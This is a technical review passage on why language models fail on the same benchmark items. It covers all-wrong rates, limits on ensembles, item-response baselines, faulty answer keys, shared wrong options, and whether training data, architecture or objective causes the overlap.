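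Guessing explains at least part of the difference. If 52 models know nothing about a four-option question and guess independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.75⁵², or about one in three million. So an all-wrong rate near zero on a multiple-choice test is no evidence that any model understood the questions. The rate would be even less informative on yes/no comprehension items, where half of all guesses are right. The free-response result also has weaknesses, because a panel of five language models graded the answers and some questions may become ambiguous without their options.

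The MATH-500 figure also warrants caution. The best of the 67 models scored only 83.6%, which is low for a test that leading models had nearly mastered by 2025. Chen used software to extract each model's final answer and compare it with the key. An earlier version misjudged long answers, and correcting it changed one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points. If the final version still rejects correct answers written in an unexpected form, models may have solved some of the 17 problems.

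Faulty answer keys can have the same effect. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models all missed the same 107 of 3,076 medical questions (3.5%), but a newer model judged the answer keys for 65 of them to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous.

### Why pairwise figures cannot give the all-wrong rate

Chen shows that the all-wrong rate for three or more models cannot be calculated from their accuracies and the correlation between each pair alone. The table shows why, using two invented groups of three models (A, B and C), each tested on four equally common types of yes/no item.

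| Item type | Wrong in group 1 | Wrong in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | None |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both groups, each model is wrong half the time and each pair is wrong together a quarter of the time, the rate expected if the two models' errors were independent. Every pairwise correlation is therefore zero. Yet all three models fail together on 25% of items in group 1 and never in group 2, so accuracies and pairwise correlations alone cannot distinguish the two groups.

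Chen could still make a prediction by adding a standard assumption about how the errors arise, which is that each model has a hidden score on each item and answers correctly if the score is high enough. The scores are assumed to follow a normal distribution and to be correlated between models. The correlation that best matched the MATH-500 pairs was 0.78, higher than the 0.53 between the right-or-wrong marks. With that value, the calculation predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 2.1% of the problems. A version with a separate correlation for each pair predicted 2.3%. The observed 5.2% is about 2.5 times the 2.1% prediction, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4 times.

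The shortfall grew with the size of the group. For random pairs of models, prediction and observation matched, and the ratio then rose steadily to 2.5 for the full 67. Chen explains this with a simple model in which a share π of items defeats every model, while on the other items each model errs independently at a rate α. The all-wrong rate for m models is then

β(m) = π + (1 − π)αᵐ

With π = 5% and α = 20%, two models fail together on 8.8% of items and five models on 5.03%. Adding more models makes almost no difference, because the rate cannot fall below 5%. Under the hidden-score assumption, the rate can keep falling toward zero, because each extra model has some chance of getting any item right. The growing gap on MATH-500 therefore suggests that every model failed on a small set of problems for a common reason. The gap does not show whether that reason was a shared weakness or a fault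 in the answer key or the grading.

### What the all-wrong rate means for combining models

Developers sometimes combine models in the hope that one will be right where another fails. They may take a majority vote, or use a router, a program that sends each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. Both methods return an answer that one of the models gave, so both must fail when every model is wrong. If β is the all-wrong rate, their accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β, and the largest possible improvement over the best single model is

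largest gain = (error rate of the best model) − β

On MATH-500, the limit was 11.2 percentage points (16.4% − 5.2%). On multiple-choice GPQA-Diamond, it was 15.4 points, since the models never all failed the same question. The limit does not apply to a system that writes a new answer after reading the models' answers.

A low all-wrong rate makes a large gain possible but does not guarantee one. In the invented example, a majority vote in group 1 is right on 75% of items, the most that group can achieve. Group 2 could in principle reach 100%, but its majority vote is right on only 25% of items because two of the three models are wrong on three of the four item types.

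Real systems have the same difficulty. Chen tried four routers on a mixed test with 15 models, where a perfect router would have gained 4.4 points over the best single model. The best router scored 90.6%, compared with 90.1% for that model. Another router used GPT-5-mini to choose a model for each question, but it picked the best overall model every time and so gained nothing. Majority votes among three models averaged 2 points below their best member on the mixed test and 10 points below it on MMLU-Pro, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. But when Chen combined three different models of similar accuracy, the groups beat three attempts by the single best model by an average of 2.7 points.

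The results on Colombian law were similar. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. A wrong answer often won the vote even when at least one model was right.

### Mixing model families

A developer who wants models to catch one another's mistakes might choose them from different families, such as Llama and Qwen. Gorbett and colleagues tested this approach by having 15 models from five families judge whether claims were true. They mainly measured how often both models in a pair accepted the same false claim.

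For the family comparison, Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to tell true claims from false ones using the numbers inside each network rather than the models' written answers. The table gives results for two types of probe, which differ in how they set the boundary between true and false.

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
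| False claims both accept, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False claims both accept, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Mixing model families lowered the error correlation with both probes, but joint errors fell by less than a point with one probe and rose slightly with the other. The formula for joint failures explains why, since independent models with the same error rates would also have produced about half of the joint errors, and lowering the correlation does not reduce that half.

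Part of the result came from the choice of models. Two of the five families had only one model each, and those two models, which could appear only in mixed pairs, were less accurate than average and so raised the error rate for mixed pairs. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, the correlation with mass-mean probes was still lower for mixed pairs than for same-family pairs (0.30 versus 0.36), as was the rate of joint errors (8.9% versus 9.8%). With logistic probes, joint errors were 8.4% for both. Joint error rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so testing a particular pair is far more informative than knowing its models' families.

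Error correlations for written answers were similar in size overall to those for mass-mean probes, though they may differ in detail. After Gorbett and colleagues adjusted for the models' tendency to answer "yes", the average correlation was 0.25 for written answers and 0.28 for the probes.

### Forecasts and numerical estimates

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probabilities of 568 events from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Leaving out questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference.

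Spiro concludes that the three models behave like a single forecaster with some noise, but the correlation between their errors is weak evidence for this. Any two models' errors on a question are measured against the same outcome, which alone produces a high correlation. Suppose half the events happen, and two forecasters pick probabilities at random, independently of each other and of the events, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcomes contribute a variance of 0.25 to each forecaster's errors and the forecasts add 0.04, so the errors have a correlation of 0.25/0.29, or 0.86, which is higher than the figure for the real models. All three models also overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of a shared error.

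*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined a similar problem in numerical estimation. It tested 15 small models on Fermi questions, which ask for the approximate size of an unfamiliar quantity. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, but a few questions with extreme answers inflated it. Methods that limit the influence of those questions gave 0.64 to 0.67. Adjusting for the tendency of errors to vary with the size of the true answer left the correlation at 0.60 to 0.69. The models therefore tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others, and errors in the answer key explained only a small part of the overlap.

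### Predicting shared errors from how models write

Measuring shared failure normally requires questions with known answers. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (September 2026) tried to predict it from models' responses to unrelated, open-ended prompts. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 prompts and used a file-compression program to measure how similar the responses were.

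Compression programs save space by finding patterns. If two texts have patterns in common, compressing them together takes less space than compressing them separately. With C(x) for the compressed size of text x and C(xy) for that of the two texts joined together, the distance between them is

NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

If two answers each compress to 400 bytes and the joined text compresses to 500, the distance is (500 − 400)/400, or 0.25. If the joined text compresses to 780 bytes, the distance is (780 − 400)/400, or 0.95.

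Two answers can also have a low distance just because they have similar lengths or use similar characters. To remove this effect, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every answer, measured the distances again, and subtracted the part of the original distances that the shuffled versions could predict. The remainder reflects the order and structure of the writing.

They then compared this remainder with how often each of the 703 pairs of models gave the same wrong answer on ten groups of benchmarks. In all ten groups, pairs that wrote less alike shared fewer wrong answers. The average correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after controlling for the models' accuracy and for similarity in the meaning of their answers. The effect is consistent but small, accounting for about 5% of the remaining variation between pairs. Sets of five models chosen for their differences on this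 measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers under majority vote than other sets of similar accuracy.

The measure does not show why the models make the same errors. Two models may write alike because of their pretraining, fine-tuning, the instructions they received or the way the software selects each word.

### Evidence from reading tests

Most of these results come from tests that a model can fail without misreading anything. MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond require expert knowledge, MATH-500 requires calculation, and Metaculus questions are about future events. Comprehension failures may not overlap to the same extent.

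The closest evidence on ordinary reading tasks comes from two of the five datasets that Gorbett and colleagues used: BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about short passages, and RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. After the adjustment for "yes" answers, two models' written answers both accepted 20.7% of the false claims in RTE, compared with 12.9% for mass-mean probes. On BoolQ, written answers did slightly better than these probes. In the probe experiments, joint errors were more common on every dataset than they would be if the models erred independently. But because each item has only two possible answers, a shared error doesn't show whether the models misread the text in the same way.

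Tieman and Markou's ten groups of benchmarks also included MuSR, which asks multiple-choice questions about stories such as murder mysteries. The link between similar writing and shared wrong answers also held on MuSR. But answering a MuSR question takes several steps of reasoning, so a wrong answer does not necessarily come from misreading the story.

*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) studied how models read documents when the definition of an important term is absent. The researchers ranked 6,529 questions about 303 contracts, starting with those where a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the correct answer the least probability. The top 23% of the ranking contained an estimated 66% of a second model's errors. A randomly chosen question that the second model missed would rank above a randomly chosen question that it answered correctly about 85% of the time.

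A small model's difficulties can therefore predict where another model will misread a contract. The same ranking also worked for terms used in their ordinary sense, so it probably reflects general difficulty as well as any problem with missing definitions. These errors are not purely comprehension failures, because the answer depends on a definition the model has not seen.

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) compared models with people on 500 questions about collections of documents. The models had to find the relevant pages with a search tool first. People and models had similar overall accuracy but often succeeded on different questions. Agreement between people and each model, corrected for chance, was only 0.06 to 0.24 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. For 24 of the 86 questions that people got wrong, at least 70% of the models answered correctly, so a question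 that is hard for people is not always hard for a model. Some of the models' failures came from searching badly and others from misunderstanding what they had found.

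## Is shared failure anything more than shared difficulty?

Models can fail together without having any weakness in common, simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the items on a test are easy and half are hard. Two models each get 98% of the easy items right and 62% of the hard ones, and within each half their errors are independent. Both models score 80%. If their errors were independent over the whole test, they would both miss 4% of items. In fact they both miss 7.2%:

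P(both wrong) = ½ × 0.02² + ½ × 0.38² = 0.0724

That is an error correlation of about 0.20. The effect grows with the number of models. Five models like these would all miss about one item in 250, compared with one in 3,000 if all items were equally hard.

The excess has a simple form. Let q be the chance that a model misses a given item. If q is the same for both models but varies from item to item, then

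P(both wrong) = (mean of q)² + variance of q

In the example the variance is 0.18², or 0.0324, which is exactly the gap between 4% and 7.24%.

Software engineers met the same problem when they ran several versions of a program side by side, hoping they would rarely fail together. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that independently developed versions fail together more often than independence predicts. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extended their analysis to versions built by different methods, which can in theory fail together less often than independence predicts. For example, if two models each missed 38% of their hard half and 2% of their easy half, and one model's hard half were the other's easy half, both would miss only 0.02 × 0.38, or 0.76%, of items.

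### A baseline with one skill per model

Anyone who claims that models share a blind spot therefore has to find more overlap than difficulty produces. The usual baseline comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring human tests. In its common form, the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's skill, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with skill. A model whose skill equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With a = 1, the two models in the example each have a skill 3.9 units above the difficulty of the easy items and 0.5 units above that of the hard ones.

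Under this one-skill model, nothing else links the language models' answers. To test this, researchers fit it to a table of right and wrong answers, subtract the predicted probability of a correct answer from each result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and check whether the residuals correlate between language models. If only some of the language models share a blind spot, their residuals should correlate positively. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) looks for such patterns by placing language models and items on a common map, where a short distance means a language model is more likely to answer an item correctly than its skill and the item's difficulty alone would suggest.

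*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* applied the one-skill baseline to the Hugging Face and HELM leaderboards. It treated each answer option as a separate item, so the fit also accounted for how tempting each wrong option was. Some of the correlations went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

That result is ambiguous because the difficulty estimates come from the same models' answers. If every model in a study misreads garden-path sentences, the fit will give those sentences a high b, and the residuals will show nothing unusual. The researchers demonstrated the problem on HELM. When they fitted the baseline to OpenAI's models alone, the residual correlations were little more than noise. As they added other companies' models, correlations among the OpenAI models appeared.

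They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of shared errors, because it can treat every combination of right and wrong answers as a separate type of item, and within each type no correlation remains. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance what counts as ordinary difficulty. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, fitting two skills per model produced two clusters that matched the models' makers, not their accuracy or the subjects they were good at. The paper takes this as evidence of some real shared structure. On HELM one skill was enough, which could mean that the models have no blind spots in common or that they all have the same ones.

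### What remained among 24 models

Ali looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, as they would if the questions depended on the same knowledge. The study tested 24 models of up to 22 billion parameters, from ten families, on 500 questions from MMLU, the general-knowledge test behind the HELM figures. Each model answered every question four times, with the options rotated to new letters each time.

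Ali calculated the correlation between every pair of questions across the models. In the resulting matrix, a large group of questions whose scores rise and fall together produces a large eigenvalue, a number that measures how much of the variation the group accounts for. Random answers also produce large eigenvalues, up to about (1 + √(N/M))² for N questions and M models. Differences in skill between models raise the values further, so Ali compared the real eigenvalues with those from simulated one-skill data.

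With the options in their original order, the largest eigenvalue reflected skill. The second was 49.9, higher than in 99% of the simulations. Rotating the options tested whether this second pattern came from knowledge that some models lacked or from a preference for certain letters. A gap in knowledge should affect the same questions after rotation, but the pattern followed the letter of the correct answer instead. Its correlation with the original pattern was 0.60 to 0.64 when Ali matched questions by that letter, and −0.06 to 0.16 when Ali matched each question with itself.

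Most of the effect depended on Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" in 81% of its replies. Without that model, the second eigenvalue fell to 35.0, within the range that one skill can produce. Removing any other single model left the second eigenvalue above 47. A smaller excess remained in the third and fourth eigenvalues.

Ali then counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in all four rotations. A model that guesses with a fixed preference among letters has at most a 1 in 256 chance of doing this. The second eigenvalue was now 29.0, close to the simulated median of 28.2. A joint test of the second, third and fourth eigenvalues still narrowly rejected the one-skill model, with p-values of 0.026 and 0.041 for two versions of the baseline. The test rejects slightly too often, and correcting for that gave p-values from 0.017 to 0.057.

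This remainder came mainly from near-duplicate models. The residual correlation was 0.40 between Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini and 0.27 between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, while the average over all pairs was −0.04. Removing one model from each of these pairs was enough to eliminate the rejection. So was removing only Llama-3.2-1B, or dropping the 217 questions with at least one unreadable reply.

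The study is better at ruling out large effects than moderate ones. Ali simulated data in which a second skill affected 125 science and mathematics questions. The test detected this skill over 90% of the time when it was as strong as the main skill, but only about a fifth of the time when it was half as strong. The analysis also used only whether each answer was right or wrong, so it could not show whether models chose the same wrong answer.

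Ali found that the testing software can also create false patterns. When one model answered the same questions repeatedly, with separate random draws for each answer, no group of questions had scores that rose and fell together in any of 12 runs. Such groups appeared in all three runs where the questions shared a random seed or a set of worked examples. The model's knowledge was the same throughout, so the groups could only have come from the way the test was run.

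### Faulty questions

Models can also fail together because a test's answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined 37 models' answers to the roughly 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro. All 37 missed the same 160 questions, each of which had ten options. If the models guess independently, the chance that all of them miss a ten-option question is 0.9³⁷, or about 2%, so even 1,000 questions on which every model was guessing would yield only about 20 such failures. On most of the 160, something other than ignorance probably drew the models away from the keyed answer.

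The share of models choosing the most popular wrong answer varied widely between questions, spread roughly evenly from about 23%, the share expected from random choice, to 100%. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same wrong answer, and six of those seven had a wrong key or more than one correct option. Bradley regards such questions as exceptional and believes that most keys are right, but gives details only for these seven. Near-unanimity on a wrong answer is therefore a reason to check the key before looking for a weakness the models share.

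Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned this idea into a method for finding faulty items. They added a floor c and a ceiling d to the one-skill formula:

P(matches the key) = c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b))

Stronger models match the answer key more often than weaker ones on a hard but sound question, but often less when the key is wrong. Land and Bikel therefore fitted each question twice, once assuming that the chance of matching the key approaches 1 as models get stronger and once assuming that it approaches 0, and flagged those that the second version fitted better. They used answers from 114 models to about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. The method flagged 874 questions, of which 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95% had a wrong key. Some of the errors came from older datasets that later benchmarks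 had copied without checking.

GPT-5.4 made most of those judgments, using assessments from several other strong models. If strong models share a misconception, they will all reject a correct answer key, and a similar judge may agree with them. Human experts would have to check a sample of the flagged items to rule this out.

A faulty test item can look convincingly like a shared failure. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, gave twelve models mathematical word problems in eleven languages. In one problem, a man's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots", and 801 of the 900 puppies are spotted, so the answer is 89%. The Bengali and Chinese translations left out "with spots". As translated, the problem has 99 spotted puppies out of 900, or 11%, which is the answer the Bengali responses gave. The answer key still listed 89%, and all twelve models scored zero in both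 languages on this problem and on a second version of it.

Beesetty had asked Claude Sonnet 5, one of the twelve models tested, to classify the failures, and it labelled 27 of 32 responses to the defective items as noticing an important detail and then dropping it. Two rounds of native speakers found 4 and 8 such cases in the same responses. Comparing the numbers in each translation with those in the original did not reveal the fault, because every number was still there. These were not comprehension failures, since the keyed answer did not follow from the text the models had read. A count of shared failures would still have included the items as strong evidence, because every model was marked wrong and many gave the same answer.

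### Errors in the same direction

Numerical questions partly separate shared failure from shared difficulty because a wrong answer can be too high or too low. A hard question should make two models' errors larger, but difficulty alone should not push them in the same direction. If the two models' errors were equally large on every question, and each was independently as likely to be too high as too low, the correlation between their errors would be zero.

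*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* examined such errors on 529 Fermi questions, using about 2.5 million answers from 15 models. It measured each error in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too high counts as +1 and one ten times too low as −1. The models' errors still had a correlation of 0.64 to 0.67 when extreme questions were given less influence, which difficulty in the one-skill sense cannot explain.

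All 15 models overestimated quantities below a million and underestimated those above a billion, as they would if they fell back on a typical number when unsure. This tendency accounted for only a small part of the overlap in their errors, since the correlation hardly changed when the researchers removed it. For a typical model, combining 30 answers to the same question reduced the error by only 1.7%, and about 91% of the variation in its errors came from a component common to all its answers to a question.

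To look for mistakes in the answer key, the researchers flagged 29 questions (5.5%) on which the models largely agreed with one another but differed from the key by a factor of about 30 or more. Only four had an answer that could be checked independently, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were poorly defined. Leaving out all 29 reduced the typical shared error by only about 5%. But the audit would miss a wrong answer in the key if the models also disagreed with one another on that question. The study does not identify the cause of the remaining correlation, which could be similar training text or something in the questions.

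### Why models choose the same wrong option

On a multiple-choice test, the nearest equivalent to an error's direction is the wrong option a model chooses. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, modeled these choices for 189 models and 31,554 items. The core of their model, which dates from 1972, gives option k of an item the probability

P(k) = exp(aₖθ + cₖ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼθ + cⱼ)

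where cₖ is the option's general appeal and aₖ determines how that appeal changes with skill. Each wrong option can therefore attract models of a particular level. Using only the items that a model got wrong, Fei and colleagues could rank models almost as they did with all the answers (a rank correlation of 0.94).

Two models may agree on wrong answers just because they are equally skilled. Suppose weak models spread their errors evenly over three wrong options, while stronger models have learned to reject two of them more often, so that 80% of their errors fall on the third option and 10% on each of the others. When both models are wrong, two weak ones will choose the same answer a third of the time and two strong ones 66% of the time (0.8² + 2 × 0.1²), even if their errors are otherwise independent. This could explain some of the higher agreement that Kim and colleagues found between accurate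 models.

An option may appeal to models because of their shared training. Fei and colleagues estimate appeal from models' answers, so their data cannot separate the effect of that training from the effect of the option itself. A comparison with people helps a little. According to *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025), even when small models answered incorrectly, they picked the students' most common wrong answer more than half the time. Many of the options that mislead models therefore mislead people too. But models learn from text that contains people's misconceptions, so the match doesn't rule out an effect of training.

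Models also seem to need some understanding of an item before they favor a particular wrong option. In *ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogies in several languages, models that missed the same item tended to choose the same wrong option. In Arabic, near-matches to the right answer accounted for 34.4% of errors and randomly chosen options for 26.9%. In Amharic, where the models did little better than chance, each type of wrong option accounted for about a third.

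A model can favor a wrong option even without seeing the passage. Bradley took nine questions from a reading test, removed the passages, and put each question to GPT-4o 1,200 times with the options in random order. On three questions, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. When Bradley also removed the questions and asked the model to pick from the list of options, it still chose some options much more often than others, though the most common choice sometimes changed. If several models share these preferences, they could give the same wrong answer on a reading test without having misread the passage in the same way.

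### Which measures survive the difficulty objection

| Observation | What could produce it without a shared blind spot | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the same items | Differences in difficulty | Compare with a fitted one-skill model |
| Items that every model misses | Very hard items, faulty keys | Have people verify the keys |
| The same wrong option | Tempting options, letter preferences, faulty keys | Rotate the options; repeat without the passage |
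| Numerical errors in the same direction | A tendency towards middling numbers, misleading wording, faulty keys | Adjust for the size of the answer; verify the keys |

When models fail on the same questions, that is only weak evidence of a shared weakness, because ordinary differences in difficulty can produce the same pattern. This also applies to the all-wrong rate, including Chen's free-response figure, although the free-response format at least removes tempting options. Agreement on the same wrong answer is stronger evidence, since difficulty alone does not favor one wrong answer over another. But the answer key could be faulty, or the option could tempt almost any test-taker, and both explanations have to be ruled out before concluding that the models share a weakness.

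Comparing pairs of models on the same items avoids much of this problem. Every pair faces the same hard questions, tempting options and faulty answer keys, so these cannot easily explain why two Phi models share far more errors than other pairs of similar accuracy. This supports the claim that closely related models share more errors than difficulty predicts. But these comparisons cannot detect a blind spot common to every model, because it would look like difficulty. To find one, researchers need to compare the models with other test-takers, such as people who find the item easy.

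## Is the common cause the data, the architecture or the objective?

Closely related models share more errors than question difficulty predicts, but they usually have several things in common. Two Llama models have similar training text, the same network design and the same pretraining objective, and Meta probably fine-tuned them similarly. The architecture term in Kim and colleagues' regression combines these factors. To separate them, researchers have to train models that differ in only one respect.

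### Changing the text or the network

During training, a developer can track a model's loss on ordinary text and its loss on a test. A loss-to-loss curve plots one against the other. Every saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint, gives one point, and the points move towards the bottom left as both losses fall. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, drew such curves from over 6,000 checkpoints. For the test loss, they gave a model each question and measured its loss on the correct answer. The curves roughly follow

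L_test ≈ K(L_text − E_text)^γ + E_test

where E_text and E_test are the lowest losses that models trained on a given text can reach, and K and γ set the shape of the curve. If two kinds of model lie on the same curve, then two models that predict text equally well will also do about equally well on the test. If a change in training moves the curve, they won't.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a Llama transformer and a Mamba model, both with about 420 million parameters, on each of three text collections. Mamba is a state-space model, which replaces attention with a fixed-size running summary that it updates at every token. The curve moved substantially when they changed the text collection, but hardly at all when they replaced Llama with Mamba. The tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) had a minor effect, and model size, context length and optimizer settings had almost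 none.

These are the average losses on five tests after about 8 billion tokens of training:

| Training text | Llama | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (web pages chosen for educational value) | 4.04 | 3.88 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted material | 4.68 | 4.70 |
| C4 (general web pages) | 4.78 | 4.75 |

Changing the training data moved the average by up to 0.87, while changing the architecture moved it by at most 0.16. But much of the data's effect comes from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Without MMLU, changing the data moves Llama's average by no more than 0.25, not far above the largest difference between architectures (0.17). The fitted curves use far more checkpoints than the table, so they are stronger evidence for the overall finding. Still, the training data may affect a model's knowledge more than its reading comprehension.

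Two models with the same average loss can fail on different questions, just as two models with the same average score can. The loss on the correct answer also doesn't show which wrong answer a model prefers. Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open whether models on the same curve behave alike.

### Three architectures, word by word

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared predictions for individual words. They trained a transformer, a Mamba model and an RWKV model, which is a modern recurrent network that reads one token at a time and carries a summary forward. They trained each one six times from different random starting points. In each set of parallel runs, the three networks received the same passages in the same order, about 2 billion tokens in all.

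The researchers then measured the probability each model gave to tens of thousands of words in sentences outside its training data. From step 80 of 4,000 onwards, the log-probabilities of any two models had a correlation of at least 0.93, even when their architectures differed.

They also tested how well three simple cues could predict these probabilities:

- **Frequency:** how common the word is.
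- **N-gram probability:** how often the word follows the few words before it. For "worked" in the chef sentence, a 5-gram model would count how often "worked" follows "chef hired last month".
- **Semantic similarity:** how close the word's meaning is to that of the preceding words, as measured by a separate program that represents words as lists of numbers.

Together, the three cues explained up to 98% of the variance. This peak came early in training, when the models mostly followed word frequency. As training continued, their predictions depended more on longer word sequences and the cues explained less, but still at least half of the variance in every model tested, including transformers with 12 billion parameters. The same phases appeared with two different training datasets.

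According to the argument from text probability, models should learn simple cues like these first. For example, semantic similarity links "mail" to "mailman" no matter who delivered the mail. All three architectures came to rely on such cues at similar points in training, so this reliance doesn't require a transformer's attention mechanism.

However, a correlation of 0.93 is weaker evidence about comprehension than it seems. Any competent model gives "of" a high probability in many places and a rare noun a low one, and this contrast alone produces a large correlation. The correlation also leaves about 14% of the variance in one model's predictions unexplained by the other's. Two models could agree on nearly every word and still differ at "worked" in the chef sentence.

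The Mamba and RWKV models were also small, with 130 and 169 million parameters, and their training ended early. Among the transformers, the cues' explanatory power fell most in the largest models, which also did better on benchmarks. Agreement between architectures on simple cues may therefore be weak evidence about the more complex abilities that develop later.

### A common order of learning

*The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether models learn grammar in the same order. The researchers used BLIMP, a test with 67 grammatical challenges of 1,000 sentence pairs each. A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence, such as "Galileo had talked to Bell," a higher probability than the faulty one, "This car had talked to Bell." A model's accuracies on the 67 challenges form a profile of what it has learned so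 far, and the researchers correlated these profiles between models.

Two sizes of GPT-2, matched by how well they predicted text, had profiles that correlated above 0.9 throughout training. They also tended to pass and fail the same sentence pairs, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.83. At that level of agreement, two models that each get two thirds of the pairs right would have the same result on about 92% of pairs, compared with 56% if their errors were independent. Each model would share nearly nine in ten of its errors with the other.

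The profiles of finished models from other researchers, including some with different designs, correlated at 0.6 to 0.8 with that of the smaller GPT-2. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, was the most similar, and the large version of GPT-2 was the least. Training the small model on web pages, film subtitles or news instead of Wikipedia and books changed its profile more than a new random start did, but the difference shrank as training went on.

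Choshen and colleagues conclude that learning is approximately one-dimensional. Suppose a model's accuracy on each challenge depends only on how far it has moved along a common path, and average accuracy rises steadily along that path. Two models with the same average must then be at the same point, so they have the same accuracy on every challenge and the same weaknesses. As predicted, two models were most alike when their average scores were closest, and became less alike again once one overtook the other.

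This path resembles the one-skill model from item response theory, with t as the skill and a challenge's place in the order as its difficulty. Some of what researchers subtract as ordinary difficulty may therefore come from how these models learn. The comparison with people supports this, because the small GPT-2's profile never reached a correlation of 0.5 with human accuracy. However, people may do well on so many of the challenges that a high correlation is hard to reach.

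On some challenges, accuracy fell towards zero as training continued. One of them can be solved by always preferring words like "she" to words like "herself", a preference that can be learned from simple word statistics. Models did well on it early in training and worse later, presumably because they had learned some other generalization that helped them predict text but gave the wrong answer here.

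Shared text does not produce this common order by itself. The researchers also built a 5-gram model from the same Wikipedia and book text, and its profile was quite different from that of a neural model with the same average score. The order seems to require a neural network as well.

The two studies measured different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding that text matters most for loss-to-loss curves. Large collections of English contain much the same grammar but differ greatly in how much school science they contain. Swapping one collection for another should therefore affect knowledge questions more than items like the chef sentence, though neither study tested this directly.

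### Comparing errors across architectures

Goel and colleagues made a small comparison of this kind using CAPA, their chance-corrected measure of similarity. They compared a Mamba model and a transformer, both from the developer of Falcon, with Llama and Mistral transformers of similar accuracy.

| Pair | Pretrained only | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
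| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |

Among the pretrained-only models, the two from the same developer, the Falcon transformer and Falcon Mamba, were the most alike despite their different architectures. Goel and colleagues suggest that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. But in the same table, Llama and Mistral were always closer to the Falcon transformer than to Falcon Mamba, which is evidence that architecture matters. After instruction tuning, the transformers from different companies were more alike than the two Falcon models. Architecture could explain that, but so could differences in how the developer trained its two models. With so few models and such low similarity values, the comparison doesn't rule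 out a modest effect of architecture.

### Changing the objective

Every network compared so far in this section predicts the next token. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that this task may be the main reason their models went through the same phases. Testing that idea requires models trained with a different objective.

Weller and colleagues' paired encoders and decoders are the clearest example, although they differ in attention direction as well as objective, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. An encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2% on a standard inference test, ahead of a decoder with 400 million (88.2%). Training a finished decoder to predict masked words for another 50 billion tokens did not close the gap, which suggests that the objective a model starts with can have a lasting effect.

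The encoders also chose gender-neutral pronouns for a person in a sentence much more often than their paired decoders did, though both kinds favored male pronouns. Their training text was identical, so the text alone did not determine these preferences. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because the encoders filled in a hidden word while the decoders compared whole sentences.

*Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 38 models. Next-token training gave better results early on, but masked-word training later overtook it on most kinds of task, with the largest gap on question answering. For a fixed training budget, starting with next-token prediction and then switching to masked-word training worked best. According to *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder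 Continued Pretraining* (2026), none of the earlier comparisons analyzed why switching helps.

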